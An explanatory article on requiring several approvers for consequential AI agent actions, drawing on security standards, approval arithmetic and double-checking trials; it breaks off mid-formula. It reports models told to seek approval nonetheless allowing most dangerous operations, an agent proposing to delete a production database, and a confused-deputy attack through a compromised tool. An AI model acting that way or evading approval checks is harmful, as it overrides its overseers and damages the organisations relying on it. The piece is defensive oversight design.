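# Multi-party sign-off on consequential AI agent actions

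## What multi-party sign-off is and why it is applied to AI agents

Multi-party sign-off is a rule that an action can run only after two or more approvers agree to it. Banks, armed forces and software teams have long applied such rules to people. Companies now apply them to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to take actions such as running commands, moving money or changing records. An approver can be any person or other AI system whose agreement counts towards letting the action run. Because every approval takes time, companies usually require sign-off only for consequential actions, meaning those that are hard or impossible to undo, or that affect people or systems beyond the task.

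### One action, from proposal to record

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a three-step loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome, then starts again. The model itself only produces output. A surrounding program, the harness, translates that output into commands and feeds the results back. Because the harness can hold a command until somebody has agreed to it, it is the natural place for an approval checkpoint.

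Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a production database, the live copy that it reads and writes all day. An engineer on the night shift asks the company's AI agent to fix a fault that has been slowing the database down. The agent reads the error logs, tries two small repairs without success, and then proposes to delete the database and rebuild it from the latest backup. This would be a reasonable repair on a test copy, but on the production database it would erase every order placed since the backup. A similar plan figured in an outage at Amazon involving its coding agent Kiro.

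With sign-off in place, the harness recognises that the proposed command needs approval and, instead of running it, sends a request to the eligible approvers. The engineer is the requester, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Each approver reads the request and agrees or refuses. Once enough of them have agreed, the harness passes the command to an account that has permission to delete databases. The agent's own account must lack that permission, or the agent could delete the database without approval. The final step is to record the exact command, the requester, the approvers, the times and the result.

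*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) assigns these steps to four components. A planner drafts the action, a policy gate allows or blocks it, an executor runs only what the gate allows, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is a file of fixed rules rather than a panel of approvers, but the division of labour is the same.

Jing also tested the simpler approach of telling the model to ask first. Three models from different families received a standing instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 cases five times. Together they allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the request "please execute this" by itself as approval. The models judged written cases rather than running a live system, so the figure may not carry over to any particular company. It is still high enough that the checkpoint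 should go in software that the model's reading of its instructions cannot affect.

### Three terms

Separation of duties, the broadest of the terms, is the rule that no single party may both propose and approve, or both approve and carry out, the same sensitive action. One approver can satisfy the rule if that approver neither proposes the action nor carries it out.

Dual authorization is narrower: two approvers must agree. It is the two-person form of multi-party sign-off.

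A k-of-n rule generalises this by requiring approval from any *k* of *n* eligible approvers. A company with five database administrators, for example, might require 2-of-5. A group of *k* − 1 dishonest approvers cannot approve a request on their own, and *n* − *k* approvers can be absent without blocking a sound request. So 2-of-5 tolerates one dishonest approver and three absent ones, while 5-of-5 tolerates four dishonest approvers but stops all work if one person is absent. Raising *n* without raising *k* has a drawback, because a requester who can choose among the approvers will learn which ones read requests least carefully.

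### Where the rule comes from

The idea is much older than computers. Jing traces separation of duties to accounting and financial workflow, and names the four-part design after an arrangement in imperial China, where one department drafted, a second reviewed and a third executed. In bookkeeping, separation of duties usually means that the clerk who records payments does not also hold the cash. Banks use a version called maker-checker, in which one employee (the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) releases it. Two people take part, but only the checker is an approver.

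In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included the principle, which they called "separation of privilege", among eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different parties can hold the keys. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers. Their examples from outside computing were the bank safe-deposit box and the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which a weapon fires only if two people give the correct command. They also mentioned a user who wants a file to change only if two users agree, which is multi-party sign-off in its modern sense. The standard file permissions of the time could not express such a rule, so the user had to program it.

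Saltzer and Schroeder allowed the keyholders to be "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals". An AI system acting as second approver easily fits that wording, but it fits some later standards less well.

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, built separation of duties into a formal model of data integrity. They argued that commercial security is mainly about preventing fraud and error, while military security is mainly about secrecy. In their model, users can change important data only through certified procedures, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it. Under this model, the online shop's agent would have no raw delete command, only a rebuild procedure that someone other than the engineer had checked beforehand.

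Nash and Poland examined a security product widely used for financial transactions and found that it separated duties sensibly but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules. They also discussed dynamic separation of duty, where a person's eligibility depends on what that person has already done. Under such a rule, two bank clerks can each be maker on some payments and checker on others, but neither can be both on the same payment. Most sign-off rules for agents need to be dynamic, because an engineer who requests one action may be a good approver for another.

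Auditors are most likely to cite the wording in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes. Control AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organization to identify and document which duties need separating, then set access rights to match. NIST adds that the staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. Control AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires two authorized individuals to approve certain commands or actions before they can execute. NIST lets each organization decide which commands and actions this covers. It suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder, and it tells organizations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The catalogue has separate dual-authorization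 entries for configuration changes and audit information.

### Three purposes, which can come apart

People adopt multi-party sign-off to have a second reader catch mistakes, to prevent one dishonest or compromised party from acting alone, and to establish who is accountable for the decision.

A sign-off rule can protect against some kinds of failure and not others. Saltzer and Schroeder made a broader claim, writing that once different parties hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can defeat the lock. This holds almost by definition for a breach of trust, since one keyholder cannot open the lock alone. For accidents, it depends on the kind. The lock stays shut if one keyholder turns a key by mistake, but it opens if both turn their keys because they share a false belief.

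NIST gives narrower reasons, presenting dual authorization as a way to reduce risk from insider threats and separation of duties as a way to reduce malevolent activity without collusion. Neither explanation mentions honest mistakes, which are a large part of what worries people about agents. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies begin their case for human approval with an agent's "erroneous or unexpected decision" that deletes important data. Companies are thus adopting a control that NIST justified as protection against dishonest insiders and relying on it to catch unintentional errors.

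The database example shows how much the purposes can differ. Suppose the nightly backup job failed silently three days ago, so rebuilding the database from the "latest backup" would destroy three days of orders.

Suppose first that the company requires two database administrators to approve a deletion, each with a personal login and a hardware key. An attacker who has stolen one administrator's login and key cannot delete anything, because the other administrator receives a request that nobody can explain and refuses it. The company also has a good record of who approved each deletion. But if both administrators wrongly believe that the backup runs every night, and the request gives them no reason to check, they will approve the deletion in good faith and the company will lose the orders.

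Now suppose that the engineer and a careful colleague together compare every request with the backup log, then confirm it with two clicks from a shared team account. They notice the stale backup within a minute. But this rule does not protect against theft, since anyone with the team password can supply both clicks. It also does little for accountability, because the confirmations are logged only under the team's name. NIST warns about shared accounts for this reason.

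A third company might route every request to two senior managers, who approve them from their phones between meetings without reading them. This is rubber-stamping, or approving a request without judging it. The mistake goes through, and so would a request from an attacker who had taken over the engineer's account. The company has a record of two approvals, but it provides poor accountability because the managers answer for a decision they never really made, and each can say they relied on the other.

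Knowing that a company requires two approvers is of little use on its own, because the company can meet the requirements for one purpose of sign-off without meeting those for the others. Catching mistakes requires approvers with the knowledge and time to check the facts. Stopping a single bad actor requires separate credentials and at least one approver whom that actor does not control. Accountability requires named individuals and a record that others can trust.

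### What changes when an agent makes the proposal

The most obvious change is volume. An administrator might propose a few dangerous operations in a month, while a group of agents can propose that many in an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that the online shop's agents raise 200 requests a day and each takes three minutes to read properly. With two approvers per request, the company would spend twenty hours of staff time a day on reading. No company will sustain that for long, so it will either require sign-off for fewer actions or approvers will spend less time on each request. One of the failures Reid and colleagues examine is oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene.

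Agents' speed is the best argument for requiring approval before an action instead of supervising the action as it happens. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. A person watching the screen might interrupt a colleague who is typing a deletion command, but an agent issues the command and moves on within seconds, before anyone can interrupt it. As Jing puts it, an agent that produces an incorrect action "has already acted". The same speed means that the wait for two signatures, which adds little to a human process that takes days, can become the longest part of an agent's task.

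The description that comes with an agent's request also reads well whether or not it is right. A junior engineer's foolish proposal is often easier to spot because it is vague or skips the part about the backup. The agencies point out that developers typically train language models to produce text resembling what people rate highly, not to recognise where their knowledge stops, so a model can fill a gap in its knowledge with a plausible statement. In the example, the agent might write that "a current backup is available" because backups usually are. Because the same model made the error and wrote the summary, an approver who reads only the summary is checking the agent's work against its own account.

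The last difference is that an agent has no authority of its own in the company. It works with permissions that people have given it, often more than the requester has. This creates what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The agencies illustrate it with a procurement agent that has broad access to an organisation's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through crafted requests, uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because every action ran under the trusted agent's identity.

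Borrowed authority also makes it harder to tell how many parties have signed off. If the engineer sets the agent to work and then approves what it proposes, there appear to be a maker and a checker, but only one person has taken part. A two-person rule may deter human insiders, who risk their jobs if a colleague reports them, but there is no obvious equivalent for the agent, so the deterrence has to work on the people around it.

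Official guidance on adapting the old controls is still incomplete. NIST plans versions of its catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents, under a project it now calls NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. By late October 2026 it had published a concept paper and an annotated outline, and the outline covers predictive AI, not agents. The six cyber agencies go further. They recommend approval by several agents for actions of moderate stakes, and for high stakes the same consensus with human approval on top. They name the deletion of critical records as a case for a human checkpoint, and they want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when such a checkpoint applies. (They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, in which case the online shop should not have let its agent near the production database at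 all.)

On that advice, two AI reviewers and one person could approve the rebuild. This counts as multi-party sign-off but falls short of NIST's dual authorization, which calls for two authorized individuals. Whether the difference matters for safety depends on how often the AI reviewers and the person would miss the same stale backup, which neither text measures.

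## How much a second approver adds: the arithmetic and the trials

How much a second approver adds depends on how often both approvers miss the same bad request. The simplest assumption is that they miss independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. If each approver misses a bad request with probability *m*, the chance that the request collects at least *k* approvals from *n* approvers is then

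$$P(\text{bad request passes}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} m^{j} (1-m)^{n-j}$$

Each term in the sum is the chance that exactly *j* approvers miss the problem. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses the same formula for committees that accept or reject projects.

One value for *m* comes from a March 2026 simulation trial, in which hospital nurses who checked medicines alone missed 33.7% of the errors that researchers had planted. The formula also works for sound requests if *m* is replaced with the chance that an approver approves one. As an illustration, the table below sets that chance at 95%, so each approver wrongly refuses one sound request in twenty.

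| Rule | Bad requests that pass | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 33.7% | 5.0% |
| 2-of-2 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| 2-of-3 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| 2-of-5 | 54.6% | under 0.01% |
| 3-of-5 | 21.5% | 0.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.4% | 22.6% |

Under 2-of-2 approval, a bad request passes only if both approvers miss it, which happens 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11%, of the time. False blocks almost double, because either approver can wrongly reject a sound request.

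The 2-of-5 rule lets through more bad requests than a single approver does, because any two of the five people can approve a request. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that raising *k*, the number of approvals required, while *n*, the number of possible approvers, stays fixed makes every request less likely to pass, good or bad. Raising *n* while *k* stays fixed has the opposite effect.

The 55% figure assumes that all five approvers can read the request and that a refusal counts only as a missing approval. If the first refusal closes the request, only the first two answers matter and the figure drops back to 11%. A "2-of-5" policy is therefore incomplete until the company decides what a refusal does.

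On these numbers, 4-of-5 is better than 2-of-2 in both columns, but it takes up to five people's reading time instead of two. Reading time is central to Sah and Stiglitz's analysis. They note that if evaluation cost nothing, an organisation could easily reach error-free decisions by adding evaluators and adjusting *k*. That conclusion also assumes the evaluators are independent.

Whether extra approvals are worth requiring depends on how rare bad requests are. If 1 request in 100 is bad, moving from one approver to 2-of-2 stops about 22 more bad requests and refuses about 470 more sound ones for every 10,000 requests. Ignoring the time spent reading requests, the second approver is worthwhile only if an average bad action does at least 21 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a sound one. Deleting a production database easily does that much harm, but restarting a test server probably doesn't.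 Moving from 4-of-5 to 5-of-5 is much harder to justify, because a bad action would have to do more than about 470 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

### Approvals in series and in parallel

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging a pair of evaluators. In a hierarchy, the second evaluator sees only the projects the first accepts, so a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In a polyarchy, a project that one evaluator rejects can go to the other, and either can accept it alone. If each evaluator accepts a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is never negative, so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones. A hierarchy does better when accepting a bad project is the serious mistake, and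 a polyarchy does better when most projects are good or missing a good one is a serious loss.

With the nurses' miss rate, a hierarchy of two lets through 11% of bad requests and a polyarchy lets through 56%. No company would choose a polyarchy for its most dangerous actions, but it can create one by accident. Suppose the online shop lets either the database team or the on-call manager approve an urgent deletion. Both approvers are competent, but an engineer who is refused by one can try the other, so the shop has less protection than it would with a single approver.

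A hierarchy, like a 2-of-2 committee, requires both evaluators to accept, but it can take less work because the second evaluator reads only what the first has accepted. For agent requests the saving would be small. If 1% of requests are bad, the first approver refuses about 6% of all requests, and the second still has to read the other 94% or so. The second approver also knows that somebody has already said yes, which can change how carefully that person reads.

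### The trial with 82 nurses

The trial that supplied the 33.7% also tested independence. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes the trial, which Westbrook led. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs. Each pair worked under two conditions, in random order. In one, a single nurse checked each medicine. In the other, both nurses separately checked the "five rights", which include the right drug and the right dose. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to catch an error.

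| Nurses | Caught alone | Caught in pairs | Pairs, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

The last column is calculated from the formula, and the other columns show results. After statistical adjustment, pairs caught 11% more errors than single nurses in relative terms (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%). Experienced nurses accounted for all of the gain, with a 26% improvement. Early-career nurses had an adjusted fall of 2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. Double-checking took about five extra minutes for each set of medicines.

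The difference by experience is odd. Working alone, the early-career nurses caught more errors than the experienced ones, so part of the experienced group's improvement came from a low starting point. Junior nurses may defer to the other checker while senior nurses take the second check as a reason to be careful, but the trial was not designed to test that. A subgroup result from 41 pairs is also weak evidence for a staffing rule. The evidence is stronger for the overall result that a second checker helped, giving about half the improvement expected if the two checks were independent.

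### Why pairs fall short of the formula

Some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose that one in five planted errors was invisible to every nurse, and that each nurse independently missed 17% of the rest. One nurse would then catch 66% of all the errors and a pair would catch 78%, almost exactly as in the trial. A third nurse would raise that to just under 80%, compared with 96% if nurses missed all errors independently, and adding more nurses could not raise it above 80%.

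That example is extreme, but any variation in difficulty has a similar effect. If *m* varies from one request to the next, the chance that two approvers both miss is

$$E[m^2] = (E[m])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)$$

The first term on the right is the simple formula's result, and the variance is added to it. This happens even if the two approvers never talk to or copy each other. In hospitals, an independent check is one that each checker makes without knowing the other's result. This removes one source of shared mistakes, but it doesn't help when two database administrators both wrongly believe that the backup runs every night. AI approvers with similar training may share even more of their misses than people do.

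The second explanation is reduced effort. Social loafing is the tendency to put less into a task because someone else is also responsible for it. To measure it, the trial compared how many errors a nurse caught when working alone with how many the same nurse caught as first checker in a pair. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors alone, which implies that their rate fell from 73% to about 58% when they knew that a colleague would check too. Westbrook puts the drop for nurses in general at 10%. (Her article says that nurses were less likely to catch errors "when working in pairs". This has to mean each nurse individually, since the pairs caught more between them.)

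These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the shortfall came from loafing. If every nurse in a pair caught 10% fewer errors than alone, each would catch about 60%, and an independent pair would catch 84%. Loafing would then account for about 5 of the 11 points between 88.6% and 77.7%, leaving about 6 for errors that are hard for everyone to catch. This estimate assumes that the second checker slackened as much as the first. The split matters because making approvers more accountable can restore effort, but it will not reveal a problem that neither can see from the request.

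### Double-checking on real wards

In the simulation, the researchers made sure that the checks were independent. Westbrook and her colleagues had earlier watched what nurses do when a written policy requires independent checks. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors.

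Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses and described the procedure step by step with a flow chart. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them, or 1.0%. For 92.5%, they did a primed check, in which one nurse shared details that could steer the other, such as the drug's name. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. Nurses usually followed the visible part of the policy, having two people at the bedside, but almost never checked independently, which was supposed to make the policy work. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, also distinguishes a recorded check from one in which the second nurse actually verified something.

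Errors were about as common with a double-check (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100). The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, which partly explains the high rates. After adjustment, the odds ratio for an error was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time to find that nurse. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day.

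Westbrook concludes that large studies have "confirmed the absence of any safety benefit" of double-checking as nurses practise it. The interval doesn't quite support that, because it includes a one-third reduction in the odds of an error. The comparison group was also small and unusual, consisting of 231 doses for which nurses skipped the required check. They may have skipped it when the dose was simple or when the ward was in chaos, which would bias the result in opposite directions. A fairer reading is that primed checks have no demonstrated benefit and certainly take a lot of nurses' time. The study found too few independent checks to show how well they work on a ward.

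For 1,577 other doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines, the policy let nurses decide whether to ask for a double-check. They did so for 416 doses, which had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.95. Independence cannot explain the difference, because only seven of the optional checks were independent. The researchers suggest that nurses asked for a second check when they were unsure. A nurse with a specific doubt gives the second nurse something to look for, and the second nurse knows that the doubt is real. Dose errors accounted for most of the difference, which fits this explanation because nurses can have specific doubts about a dose.

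The comparison may still be biased, because nurses chose which doses to check. They were more likely to ask for a second check when they were not multitasking, and a nurse with time to ask may have been more careful throughout. The researchers adjusted for 13 factors, including multitasking, but could not adjust for how careful each nurse was. If nurses instead picked out the doses most likely to be wrong, the true benefit is larger than the measured one. Only a trial that randomly assigned the option of a second check could settle how large the benefit is.

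Other hospital evidence is mixed and mostly weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of these linked double-checking with fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. No study measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether or how they had separated independent checks from primed ones. A much older comparison, which *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites as a classic, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

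Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) found a greater benefit from a second checker in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*. They assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks in a simulated case with planted errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found errors, compared with two of the 22 in the single-check group. This is more than the formula gives for two independent checkers who each succeed 9% of the time, but the counts are so small that the excess may be luck. Most pairs still missed the errors. In some cases the first nurse had noticed something, but the second offered false reassurance, which removed a doubt that might have led them to catch the mistake.

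Westbrook wants hospitals to drop the universal rule and let nurses decide when they need a second check. She cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. The unit recorded no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 children. This is a reasonable policy for tired staff who know when they are unsure. It would work badly for an AI agent that decided for itself when to ask, because an agent can propose a disastrous command in confident language. Her proposal also leaves out theft and fraud, since none of these studies tested whether a second signature stops a dishonest colleague.

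Blind checks are easier to run for agent approvals than on hospital wards. Two nurses at a bedside will talk, whatever the flow chart requires. An approval system can withhold the first approver's answer until the second has given theirs, although the two can still phone each other.

### Pairs who monitor automation

Approving an agent's request means checking a machine's proposal against the facts, and psychologists have studied pairs of people doing something similar. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 48 students working alone and 48 two-person crews on a flight simulator. An automated aid announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, but the gauges showed the correct information, and the students knew the gauges were always accurate. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed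 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The two-person crews did no better than the students working alone.

Neither telling students that they must verify each instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside it significantly reduced their errors. Training them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 of the six, but not the number of events they missed. Like most approvers, the second crew member had other work to do, in this case multiplication problems, so the pairs were not giving the aid their full attention.

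In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how much checking people did alone and with a partner. Their 36 participants ran three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant. One task was to check 144 automated diagnoses against the raw data, which took two clicks each. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for this task. Others believed a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count. Those working alone fully checked 112.3 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner checked 84.6 each. Teams checked 125.0 on average, counting every diagnosis that at least one member checked, but this was not statistically significantly more than the average for people working alone.

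Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the gain from a second person, but their data are also consistent with loafing removing only part of it. If two people had each worked as hard as the solo participants, and skipped diagnoses independently, the team would have covered about 137 diagnoses. The teams therefore kept roughly half of the expected gain, though the experiment was too small to distinguish that from no gain. Over the 48-minute task, people working alone checked slightly more as they went on, while people with partners checked slightly less, which is more worrying for long shifts.

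*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether people who share a monitoring task do better when they expect feedback on their individual performance. When they expected only the team's performance to count, each participant found 25% fewer automation failures than participants working alone, and the two members of a team together found no more than one person did. When they expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and teams found more failures than one person did.

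Later work makes loafing look less inevitable. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people had a single task modeled on reading mammograms. They searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in 32 of them. In the first experiment, some inspectors worked alone, while others believed they were working first or second in a pair and did not see their partner's answers. Solo inspectors found 39.8% of the targets and pairs found 70.9%, more than the roughly 64% the formula gives for two independent inspectors with the solo rate. Pairs apparently exceeded that figure because people who thought they were in a pair individually found slightly more targets than those working alone, though this difference may be due to chance. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 against 1.6 for a single inspector.

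In the second experiment, the second inspector could see marks that seemed to come from the first but were scripted. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the session, then stopped with nine targets still to find. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors, 7.0 seconds against 8.9. But after the marks stopped, second inspectors found about as many of the remaining targets as people working alone, and pairs still did much better than one person.

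Earlier studies that Cymek reviews found worse results. In a simulated chemical plant, where participants had other tasks at the same time, second checkers cut their effort substantially when they could see the results of a highly reliable first checker, but not when they couldn't. In a document-checking study, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. This suggests that second approvers are most likely to reduce their effort when they are busy, when they can see the first verdict, and when that verdict is usually right. A company that puts an accurate AI reviewer first and shows its answer to a busy manager creates all three conditions. The experiments used students and other volunteers for about an hour, mostly with invented partners, so they are better evidence of which conditions matter than of how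 large the effect would be in a company.

### How extra approvers can reduce total effort

Loafing can be a sensible response to how the task is set up rather than laziness. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats reliability as a public good because everyone benefits from it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. It distinguishes systems that depend on total effort, on the weakest contributor, or on the best one. When every approver must agree, one careful reader is enough to stop a bad request, so catching mistakes is close to the best-contributor case. A second careful reader also adds least in this case. If the first catches 66.3% of bad requests, the second can catch only some of the remaining third.

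A small model shows where this leads. Suppose that all *n* approvers must agree, and that a bad action costs each of them something in blame or extra work. An approver can read carefully, which catches 66.3% of bad requests, or approve without reading. Suppose also that careful reading costs half of what it would save the approver if nobody else read. Someone working alone will then read every request. With colleagues, each approver gains from reading only when all the others would have missed the problem. If everyone behaves alike, they settle at a probability of reading, *r*, at which reading and skipping are equally attractive:

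$$(1 - 0.663\,r)^{n-1} = 0.5$$

| Approvers, all of whom must agree | Chance that each reads carefully | Careful readings per request | Bad requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 33.7% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 44% | 1.3 | 35.4% |
| 5 | 24% | 1.2 | 42.0% |

A second approver helps, but much less than the 11.4% in the earlier table suggests. Adding a third reduces the total amount of careful reading and makes the result worse than with one approver. In another stable outcome, probably a familiar one in offices, one conscientious person reads everything and the rest just sign, so the company gets one approver's protection however many people sign.

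Cheng (2005) concludes in *Redundancy and Reliability* that free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar case about guards at nuclear facilities in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey report a calculation of his in which each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15% through loafing. Teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but reliability declines in larger teams and eventually falls below that of a single operator. Sagan also warned about failures that hit every guard at once, and about people taking more risks because they feel protected. A company would be taking that kind of risk if it gave an agent wider permissions because two people have to approve its actions.

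Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. They do not show that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit, and Bunn notes that Sagan accepts this. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. The experiments tend to support Bunn on the step from one person to two. Some found no gain, several found a large one, and none of those described here found that a pair did significantly worse than one person. They did not test teams of five, where the free-rider argument is strongest.

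The model's result also depends on approvers caring only whether the bad action happens. If approvers have to answer for their own misses even when a colleague catches the request, each has as much reason to read it as someone working alone, however many colleagues there are. That would explain why promising individual feedback restored the team's advantage in the 2018 experiments. To give such feedback, a company has to record each approver's answer, including approvals of requests that a colleague refused.

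## Deciding which actions need several approvals

Approvers have limited time to read requests, so a company has to decide in advance which of its agents' actions need several approvals. It sorts actions by type, such as "delete a production database" or "refund more than $500", so that nobody has to argue about how to classify a request while it is waiting.

### A sorting procedure

Each kind of action gets one of five outcomes. The agent may take it freely, take it with an undo in place, take it after one approver agrees, take it after several agree, or never take it. Four properties settle the outcome: whether the company can reverse the action, how much harm it could do, whether its effects reach outside the organisation, and whether it changes the approval rules themselves. The company works down these steps and stops at the first one that fits:

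1. The action would change the approval rules, the list of approvers, an approver's login, the agent's own permissions or the audit log. The agent may never take it. A person who needs the change requests it, and several approvers decide.
2. The action changes nothing and sends nothing outside the organisation. It runs freely.
3. The effects stay inside the organisation, and the company can restore the earlier state completely from a copy that the agent cannot alter. It runs with an undo, which means that the harness saves the copy first.
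4. The worst plausible result is a loss that the company already lets one employee risk alone, and it touches few outsiders. It needs one approver.
5. Anything left over needs several approvers.

The company can also ban actions that no legitimate task requires. Approvers then spend no time reading requests for those actions, and a persuasive request cannot get one approved.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend a similar classification, by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The steps above omit likelihood because a company rarely knows it before the agent has a track record. Once it knows, the company can change which actions need several approvers. For example, if only 1 request in 1,000 is bad, instead of the 1 in 100 assumed earlier, a second approver is justified only when a bad action would do at least about 212 times as much harm as a wrongful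 refusal, up from 21 times.

Fixed rules in software should decide which actions need several approvals. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns against relying on a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, because hostile text could lead the model to mark the request as low-risk. AWS accepts a model's assessment as an extra input if fixed rules re-check it. A simple way to do that is to let the model move a request to a stricter outcome but never to a looser one.

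The rules must also cover actions that nobody thought to list. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and a gap in the list is a misconfiguration. An unlisted action should wait for a person to approve it. This will be annoying for the first few weeks, especially with agents that write their own scripts, because a script's name may not reveal that it deletes something.

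### Six actions at the online shop

| Proposed action | Can the company undo it? | Worst plausible harm | Outsiders affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the database's error logs | Nothing to undo | Very small | None | Runs freely |
| Rebuild the test copy of the database | Yes, from a saved copy | An hour's work | None | Runs with undo |
| Refund a customer $600 | Only if the customer pays it back | $600 | One | One approver |
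| Email a price change to 80,000 customers | No | Thousands of orders at a wrong price | 80,000 | Several approvers |
| Delete the production database and rebuild it from the latest backup | Only up to the date of the backup | Every order since then | Everyone who placed one | Several approvers |
| Give its own account permission to delete databases | Yes | Later deletions need no approval | None at first | Never |

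The last row shows why the question about approval rules comes first. Granting a permission is internal, easy to reverse and harmless in itself, so the later steps would let it run with an undo available.

The two rebuilds may use almost the same command but on different databases. The harness has to check for itself which database the command would reach, because an agent that has confused the two will describe the production database as the test copy.

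The production rebuild also shows how a company can redesign an action so that it may no longer need several approvals. Suppose the harness renames the old database and keeps it for two weeks instead of deleting it. The stale backup would then cause some confusion and an afternoon of merging records, but the shop would lose no orders. One approver might be enough for that version. Deleting the renamed copy would still need several approvers, but people would have two weeks to notice a problem first.

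An action is reversible only if its undo works. Everyone at the shop believed the nightly backup was running, so they would have wrongly classified the rebuild as reversible. The harness should treat the action as irreversible if the last successful test restore was too long ago.

Deleting logs is a harder case. The six agencies describe a malicious insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". They recommend quarantining requests to delete logs until a human has reviewed them. Under the steps above, the agent may not delete logs at all. A company whose logs expire on a fixed schedule loses little from this ban, but one that keeps running out of storage may prefer to allow deletion after human review.

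### The reviewing budget

In the Sydney hospital study, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. At that rate, 1,000 requests a day would take about 107 hours of second approvers' time, or more than thirteen people working full time. Ten requests would take about an hour. Both totals double if the first approver spends as long on each request as the second. An approver might read a software request faster than a nurse checks a medicine, but at three minutes each, 1,000 requests would still take 50 hours per approver.

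It is more practical to start from the time that approvers really have. If they can spare *H* hours a day between them, each request needs *k* approvals, and each reading takes *t* minutes, the number of requests they can handle is

$$N = \frac{60H}{k\,t}$$

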